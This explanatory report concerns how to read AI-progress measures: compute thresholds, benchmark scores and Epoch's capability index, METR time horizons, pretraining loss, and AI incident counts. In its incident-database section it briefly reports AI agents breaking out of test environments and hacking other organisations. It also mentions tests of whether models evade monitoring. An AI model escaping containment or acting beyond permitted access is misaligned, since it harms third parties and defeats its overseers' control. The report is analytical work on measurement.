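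| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast counts training runs, not products, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which was derived from V3, count as one model. A law that treated each version separately would cover more models. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. Eighteen months later, the more pressing problem was that some of the most capable models had stayed below the thresholds.

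### What Anthropic disclosed

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same points on X. The totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

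Anthropic had earlier told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a correction by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). At $2 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and 40% utilisation, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. But Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, so analysts had good reason to expect 2026 models above 10^26 FLOP.

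One of them was Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of undisclosed models on LessWrong. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After Kaplan's post he replied to backslashN with a revised guess, and the counting formula shows how he got from one to the other. (The token totals and compute in the table follow from his other figures.)

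| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Nesov's compute estimate fell by a factor of four, although he cut the number of parameters by less than a third. The calculation multiplies parameters by data, and the amount of data shrinks with the number of parameters. He also halved the data per parameter. His hardware-based estimate fell to match, because he now assumes about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000, and 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes half as fast as the 8-bit ones he assumed before. The agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for the new figure, since Nesov chose both sets of assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement.

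Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins. A large model that uses its chips efficiently can cost as much to run as a model half its size that uses them poorly. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used 60–70% of its chips' capacity when answering users, but now thinks the figure is more likely to be 40%. Even an estimate that starts from prices can therefore be wrong if it assumes the wrong utilisation.

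Epoch AI's forecast is harder to check. Its median of about 30 models by the start of 2027 looks high if Anthropic mostly stayed below 10^26. But Anthropic is only one developer, and counting the others' models would require the same kinds of estimate that Kaplan found too high.

The statement has large gaps. Kaplan said "most" models and gave no figure for any single one. Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, could therefore have used more compute, as could Opus 5.5, probably. The statement also covers only models that Anthropic released, while the charts in Kaplan's post include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A small Claude model could also have learned from the outputs of a much larger one, and its own training compute would then be a poor measure of the total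 compute behind it.

Maintainers of a database therefore cannot use the statement to correct any particular record. It also does not show that Epoch AI's bands are too narrow, because an error of a factor of four would be within the band for a Likely or Speculative estimate. The direction of the errors is more worrying, because errors in the same direction do not cancel when someone averages many models or fits a trend, as independent errors partly do. If outsiders overestimated the training compute of most of one company's models for the same reason, a trend line through those estimates will be too high, and adding more of the company's models will not fix it.

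The same improvement in efficiency weakens a fixed legal threshold. In Nesov's hypothetical case, Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and methods from 2026 make each operation three times as effective, so a developer could now reach the same ability with 10^26 FLOP. Lawmakers could bring some of these models back under the law by lowering the threshold, but they would have to lower it again as methods improve. 自由時報 reports that McCandlish thinks governments should pay more attention to what models can do and to how much AI contributes to its own development.

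### Which models count as notable

Epoch AI's forecast and many published rankings of countries count only "notable" models, and the test for notability has changed. The older database guide, whose last listed edit is from February 2024, required an advance on a recognised benchmark, more than 1,000 citations, historical relevance or significant use. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* now requires more than 5,000 citations for a model to qualify on citations alone, but the changelog has no entry for this change. A model now also qualifies if its training compute cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add other models at their discretion.

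These rules affect counts by year because papers collect citations slowly. A famous paper from 2015 passes either threshold, while a good one from 2024 may need years to reach 5,000 citations. The cost test admits expensive new models immediately, even those without a paper, but it becomes stricter as the record cost rises. A model that cost $2 million passes only while the record is below $200 million. Changes in the yearly count may therefore come partly from the rules and the age of the papers.

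Delays in finding models have a similar effect. In the data behind the 2025 forecast, the yearly number of notable models with compute estimates had fallen slightly since 2021. For the aggressive scenario, Epoch AI assumed that the whole fall was due to late reporting and projected growth of 25% a year. The median scenario used 18% growth. By 2030, the aggressive scenario leads to 310 new models a year and the median scenario to 162.

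Comparisons between countries depend on the same tests. Stanford HAI (2025), using Epoch AI's data, counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. A citation test favours universities and companies that publish their research, and a cost test favours countries with rich AI companies. Raising the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000 and adding a cost test has probably favoured the United States and China over countries whose researchers publish well-regarded but cheap models.

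The choice of file matters even more. A student project, *CPSC 573 Data Cleaning Report*, found about 3,237 models in Epoch AI's full file in early 2026 and about 981 in the notable one. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but considered only 156 of them notable. The full file is therefore better for counting large models, though it still misses models that nobody has announced.

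### Counting chips

Researchers can also study compute by tracking chips, which companies must buy or rent whether or not they describe their models. To add up different types of chip, Epoch AI uses H100-equivalents, which convert each chip into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed. An H100 is rated at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, about eight times the V100's rating. ImageGPT's 2,500 V100-days therefore equal about 316 H100-days, which a cluster of 1,000 H100s could supply in under eight hours.

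The conversion to H100s depends on the number format. Most recent chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but Nvidia's new Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov. A Rubin chip is therefore worth about 2.2 times as many H100s at 8-bit speeds as at 16-bit speeds. Two analysts using different formats could count the same Rubin chips correctly and publish totals that differ by more than a factor of two.

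Chip totals measure capacity in FLOP/s and give little indication of how much compute went into one model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Its owner could use that compute to train one model above 10^26 operations or several below it, or to run experiments and answer users. Estimates that start from a company's largest cluster are therefore closer to an upper limit on a model's compute than to a best guess.

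Epoch AI publishes separate data on the chips that manufacturers sell, the companies that own them and the developers that use them. Ownership and use differ because AI developers rent much of their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A journalist who used worldwide chip sales to measure the compute available to the leading laboratories would overstate it at least twofold.

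Sales also measure only new capacity. Epoch AI reported on its *Data Insights* page in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which means it doubled about every nine months. Growth in total installed capacity also depends on how many older chips are still running.

Rated speed is a poorer guide to inference than to training. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step the chips must read its active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Large models also run on many chips that have to exchange results. On 9 November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which, according to its *Our latest work* page, adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same rated speed as the H100, so it counts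 as exactly one H100-equivalent, but its memory is over 40% faster and holds about three quarters more data. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore differ widely in how many users their chips can serve.

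## When can benchmark scores be compared across models and years?

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, so many readers rely on benchmark scores instead. Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable if the testers worked under similar conditions, but scores are often published without a description of those conditions. Comparisons over several years are harder because models reach the top of most benchmarks within a few years, and researchers then need a statistical model to put scores from old and new tests on a common scale.

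### What a score depends on

A benchmark score depends on the test set-up as well as the model.

| Condition | How two tests can differ |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Maintainers remove faulty questions or add harder ones |
| Prompt | One tester gives worked examples first, another only the question |
| Tools and agent software | The model may be able to search the web, or to run code and correct its mistakes |
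| Attempts | The tester counts the first answer, or picks one from many |
| Token budget | The model may have to stop reasoning early |
| Grader | A program, a person or another model marks the answers |
| Tester | The developer and an outsider have different access and different incentives |

Small differences in how a benchmark is run can change scores substantially. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* (2023), Clémentine Fourrier and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compared three programs that run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with the first program, 63.6% with the second and 48.8% with the third. The first two checked which answer letter the model chose, while the third checked which full answer text the model assigned the highest probability. The prompts also differed slightly.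 A reader who took one model's score from the first program and another's from the third could see a 15-point gap between two equally good models.

A model's score also depends on how many samples it generates for each question. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The model scored 75.7% when it generated six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% when it generated 1,024 and used about 172 times as much compute.

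Several conditions often change at once. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score above 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. When OpenAI released o3 four months later, Epoch measured about 10%. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, Epoch used 290 problems where OpenAI had used 180, and OpenAI had probably allowed more computation. Outsiders could not tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

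Identical conditions can also be unfair, because agent software written for one company's models may handicap another's. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, uses a small practice set to choose and adjust the software for each model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This suits readers who want to know the most a model can do, but a buyer choosing between two models would learn more from a test that gave both the same budget.

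Most benchmarks report the average over single tries, which doesn't show how reliably a model answers the same question. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 97% of the time on a single try. If its errors are independent, it will get all five of five tries at a question right only 86% of the time. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, that figure stays at 97%. The single-try average is the same in both cases, so a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs results from repeated tries.

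### Contamination and saturation

Even when the test conditions are sound, a score can also mislead if the benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, because the model may remember answers that it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. To measure its effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote more than 1,200 new problems that matched the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that could more easily reproduce GSM8K's text. The leading models showed little or no drop.

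Benchmark makers can guard against contamination by keeping questions private, but then outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Developers can also still train their models on very similar problems. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for its capability index acknowledges that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, and that the index will then overestimate their models' capabilities.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The maximum may be below 100%, because some questions have wrong answers in the key. A benchmark also can't separate models when it is too hard for all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, although the second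 was much more capable. A flat line on a chart of scores may therefore mean only that the test was too easy or too hard.

### Who chooses which scores to publish

Developers choose which results go into their own announcements and have little reason to include poor ones. Independent leaderboards are supposed to correct for this, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that the best-known one, Arena (then called LMArena), had allowed a similar kind of selection.

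"The Leaderboard Illusion" analysed about two million comparisons between models on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Arena allowed some developers to test variants privately and publish only the results they wanted, and Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper estimated that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data from users' votes, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. In one experiment, adding this data to a model's training improved its results by up to 112% on a related automated test. The paper also found that 205 of 243 models had largely stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired.

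Private testing raises scores even if every variant is equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. If random variation in scores has a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good variants will be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena rejected much of this. It said that any developer could submit models for private testing, that some submitted more than others, and that it published scores only for models that developers went on to release. It also objected that the 112% came from an automated test with a language model as judge, not from votes by Arena's users. Publishing scores only for released models partly addresses the problem, because people keep voting after a release, which should shrink the part of a score that came from luck. It does not help if a developer picks the variant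 that voters like best and releases a different one to the public. In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when Arena added it. Arena said Meta should have been clearer, and Arena changed its own policy.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Even a well-run benchmark covers only a few years of progress. Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to cover a longer period by combining many of them. It borrows from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and links them with an S-shaped logistic curve:

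expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI has a steep slope of 0.21, so a model needs only about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points. Benchmarks with steep slopes separate similar models well but soon saturate.

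The curves can be used to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1.

| | Score on Easy | Score on Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | not tested |
| Model Q | 73% | 27% |
| Model R | not tested | 50% |

P scored 50% on Easy, so its ability equals Easy's difficulty. We can set both at 130. Turning the formula around gives the distance between a model and a benchmark:

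ability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Q's 73% on Easy puts it about 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, so Q's ability is 140. Q's 27% on Hard puts it 10 points below that benchmark's difficulty, so Hard's difficulty is 150. R scored 50% on Hard, so its ability is also 150, which is 20 points above P's. The curves also predict the missing scores, which are about 12% for P on Hard and about 88% for R on Easy.

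Epoch's software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best fit the whole set of scores. It uses no information about release dates, developers or compute. The first version of the method, by Ho and colleagues, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

### What fixes the scale

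Epoch has to choose the scale's zero point and unit because the scores alone don't determine them. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave every predicted score the same, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues tied the zero point and unit to one old benchmark, WinoGrande. The current version first constrains the average difficulty and slope, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

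An ECI score therefore has meaning only relative to other models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the gap between the two reference models. This does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable than GPT-5. A model's score can also change without the model being retested, because new results for other models change the whole fit. Citations of an ECI score should therefore include the download date.

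### When few models share benchmarks

In the example, only Q connects the two benchmarks. Without Q, any gap between P and R would fit the data equally well. Suppose Q's developer had used better agent software on Hard and reported 40% instead of 27%. The estimates of Hard's difficulty and R's ability would both fall from 150 to about 144. R's lead over P would shrink by about six points, although nobody had retested either model.

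Epoch AI reduces this risk by requiring several scores per model and by running some benchmarks itself, reporting the results whether or not they favor the developer. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that results from outside sources generally weren't produced with the same agent software for every model. Epoch AI also concentrates on leading models, so small models have fewer benchmark results connecting them to the rest.

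The difficulty of new benchmarks is hard to estimate. Few models do well on them at first, and scores near zero give little information about how far a test's difficulty exceeds the models' ability. Ho and colleagues thought their method somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

Anthropic's own version of the index has a similar problem. According to an outside profile of Epoch AI, it covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable to Epoch's, even though Anthropic started from Epoch's code. Anthropic's model reports show the figures only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the image.

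### The revision of November 2026

On 4 November 2026, Epoch changed how it calculates the index (Álvarez and Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The old method estimated a single best-fitting set of values. The new one produces a range of plausible values for each model and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch publishes the average of each model's plausible values with a 90% interval.

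Epoch can now estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. According to Bogaart and colleagues, it gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. So even if the statistical model is right, a ranking that lists Astra above Opus 5.5 has a 28% chance of having them in the wrong order. The revision that made these estimates possible changed scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

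The two reference models have no interval, because Epoch fixes their scores. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its score relative to those two. The intervals also cannot account for a bias that affects all the data, such as developers publishing only their best results.

Scores near 100% remain difficult to compare. With a slope of 0.1, the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, but the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to seven. One error in the answer key could therefore change a high-scoring model's estimate considerably. A perfect score would imply infinite ability, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%, which by itself would put a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Replacing it with 99% would put the model 46 points above. The fit weighs each score against the model's other results, which should reduce the effect, but Tim H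 (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice still matters.

Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, whereas Ho and colleagues accepted any four scores. The stricter rule keeps out models with only uninformative scores, but it also requires Epoch to keep finding harder benchmarks to rate the best models.

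### What one number leaves out

The index assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false but assumed it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well, since for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their fitted curves explained 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that used images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. A company that wants a model for reading maps would therefore learn more from the separate benchmark scores than from the index.

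A high rank on the index also does not show that a model can do a particular job. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on real tasks from its office. The six included the top two models on the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Time horizons

METR builds a long series by measuring tasks in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs each AI model on the tasks six times, checks for cheating, and fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish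 several times faster than people.

Time horizons are easier to grasp than ECI points, but readers often take them too literally. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who knew the project would be faster.

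Trends in time horizons are more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves rose by 28–47% when the analysis included failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could also change the trend.

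Equal multiples of a time horizon are not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent changes of pace in the time-horizon series may come from this difference.

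The larger problem recently has been a shortage of long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to 50% is beyond the data, and small changes in the results can move that estimate a long way. Time horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

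*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update of 20 November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), leading models such as GPT-6 Astra now have a time horizon of about a working week, and that horizon doubles every 3.6 months. But *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The trend therefore applies to work that a program can check, and may not hold for work that depends on judgment. Horizons of months would be harder to interpret, because people usually do projects that long in teams, and METR's original tasks are all self-contained.

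Epoch's ECI and METR's time horizon can serve as a rough check on each other. When Epoch launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Astra's ECI score of 169 is 19 points above GPT-5's, which implies that GPT-5's time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes has doubled 3.8 times, to about 32 hours. METR's estimate of a working week is close to that, even though it comes from a new set of tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI also finds that growth in both sped up in 2024, which some readers attribute to changes in measurement.

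### Training loss against capability

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as another measure. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text at the end of pretraining, so lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Models are unlikely to reach the lowest possible loss soon, and loss does not depend on prompts or agent software.

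OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a private sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worried the change in slope might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI described the sample as small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss per token.

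Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and argued against relying on loss alone. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The first two columns of figures below come from the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column gives the abilities that Ho and colleagues estimated from public data a year earlier, on their original scale, with o1 and o3 at their high reasoning settings.

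| Model | OpenAI's loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

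Kaplan's case depends on an index that outsiders cannot recalculate, and his company has an interest in how any limit works. However, the public estimates put the four OpenAI models in the same order, with similar relative gaps. The pattern therefore does not depend on Anthropic's private tests, although this is not independent confirmation because Anthropic reuses much of Epoch's data.

Loss measures only pretraining, and much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress doesn't show up in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, the ECI rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held elsewhere, a limit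 on loss could slow progress by at most about half. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold for the leading companies' closed models, especially if a limit pushed them to put more effort into later training.

Loss values also cannot be compared between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own text, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Within one company, loss is good evidence about pretraining, and a capability index is better evidence about the finished product. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan wants companies to track a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

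### A shared format for results

Many problems with comparing scores would be easier to handle if testers published their test conditions in a standard form. Some testing software already records these conditions. Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute, saves a log of each run with the model, the settings and every answer. But other programs use different formats, and most published results appear only as a number in a table or an image.

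Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, a research group, aims to bring these results together. It defines one file format and collects contributed results in a public repository. Each record includes the source of the result, the model, the settings, the metric and the tester's relationship to the model's developer. Contributors can also include the model's answers to individual questions. The project's tools convert results from Inspect and other common testing programs into this format.

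In this format, LLaMA 65B's three MMLU scores would be three records with different settings, so readers could see why the scores differ. Users could also restrict an index to results from independent testers and see whether the rankings change. But the format cannot supply facts that a developer does not disclose. The record for OpenAI's original FrontierMath result for o3, for example, would still lack a token budget.

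## What does a rising count of AI incidents show?

Most readers turn to incident counts to learn how much harm AI does outside benchmark tests, and those counts are rising quickly. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and the OECD's monitor, AIM, reached a monthly record of 435 in January 2026. The databases are recording more harm, but that does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous, because the counts would also rise if people used AI more, journalists wrote more about its failures, or the databases' editors searched harder.

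### Editors and the AIID's count

The AIID depends on what people submit, mostly news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), co-written by AIID founder Sean McGregor, reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, although some run keyword searches or look for sources in other languages.

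A yearly total counts every entry equally, however much harm was done. Between May and July 2026, the AIID added two entries in which a delivery robot crashed into a Chicago bus shelter, and one in which Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly. The two crashes therefore add twice as much to the total as the bans.

Severity ratings could help with this, but they are hard to produce at scale. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to rate the harm in each AIID incident under ten headings. Spot-checks suggested about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. Errors of that size matter little to someone looking for the worst cases, but they could easily hide or create a small change in average severity from year to year.

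The count also depends on what the AIID's editors choose to look for. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 lists 101 new incident numbers, and his next has 108. There were 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for May to July. Part of that last increase came from Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of AI-generated media around the country's election led him to read local coverage more closely and then look back in time for incidents the foreign press had missed. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

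At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. They include 14 of the 25 entries that Atherton grouped under political influence. The previous batch had 16 entries in a similar group, so political incidents appear to rise from 16 to 25. Without the 14 Kosovo entries, they would fall to 11. That comparison is also imperfect, because Atherton had been running similar searches of Balkan news sources for the earlier batch.

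The searches improve the database by preserving incidents that English-language media would have ignored, but they make it worse for measuring trends because the amount of searching changes each quarter.

Late entries also change the totals for past years. At least 37 of the 148 entries are dated 2025, so by August 2026 the total for 2025 was probably about 400, a tenth more than the 362 Stanford HAI published in April. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that totals for earlier years keep changing. Its report gives the same figure for 2024 as the previous edition, 233, which suggests that it compares totals recorded soon after each year ended. This is fairer than comparing an updated total for 2024 with a new one for 2025, because both years have had about the same time to collect late entries. But it cannot correct for editors searching harder in the second year.

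### How AIM turns news into incidents

AIM has no editors reading submissions. Its software works through the news every day in five steps, which the OECD describes as follows:

1. Event Registry, the OECD's news supplier, groups articles about the same happening into an "event". AIM takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
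3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. If no article describes an incident or hazard, AIM drops the event.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles in leading outlets, and adds details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it does not, the event becomes a new entry.

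AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. This is a serious weakness in a count of incidents, because the press often returns to an incident months later, when somebody sues or a regulator opens an inquiry. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. When the European Commission was preparing to investigate those events, AIM logged a new incident on 4 December, with a title about an EU probe of the two companies.

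Of the 20 latest entries in the OECD's total, viewed on its live page in early December, 12 were hazards. These included a speech by the head of MI6, an investor's warning about human extinction, and two same-day entries about the same fall in Bitcoin's price. The eight incidents included reports on cybercrime in Hungary and Brazil and a new Chinese rule on insider trading. Only three of the 20 entries described a newly reported case of somebody using an AI system to cheat, or to harm or try to harm others. One of the three was a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff and police stopped before the victim lost money, so it looks more like a hazard than an incident under the OECD's definitions.

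Twenty entries are a small sample from two days, and the news that week was full of warnings about AI and encryption. Still, a journalist who cites AIM's total of about 19,660 as the number of times AI has caused harm would be badly wrong. A filter on the page removes the hazards but leaves in the general stories and duplicates.

Even AIM's growth rate is unclear from its documentation. The methodology page gives around ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another. The total on AIM's page was about 18,100 in OECD's early October version, so it grew by about 25 a day over the next two months, which is much closer to the higher figure.

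The series also has a break in November 2024. Until then, the OECD classified events with older machine-learning techniques, and it has since been re-annotating the earlier entries with language models to make the series consistent. According to the methodology page, this work covers incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. If the OECD does not also re-examine the events that the old software rejected, it can remove mistakes from the early years but cannot recover what the software missed, so the early counts would stay too low and the rise would look too steep. A trend based on AIM would be more reliable if it started after November 2024, or it should at least mark the break.

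Stanford HAI uses the AIID as its main source because it considers the records more reliable and stable. It also says both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both draw on the news and probably on many of the same articles. If the press writes more about AI, both counts will rise.

### Dividing by AI news

The OECD tries to account for press attention by comparing AIM's entries with all AI-related events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation by the OECD's team, reports that the number of incidents is rising while their ratio to all AI events remains stable. AIM's live page reports that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. The OECD's trends paper of February 2026 also uses shares of coverage, so a theme it lists as declining can still have more incidents every year.

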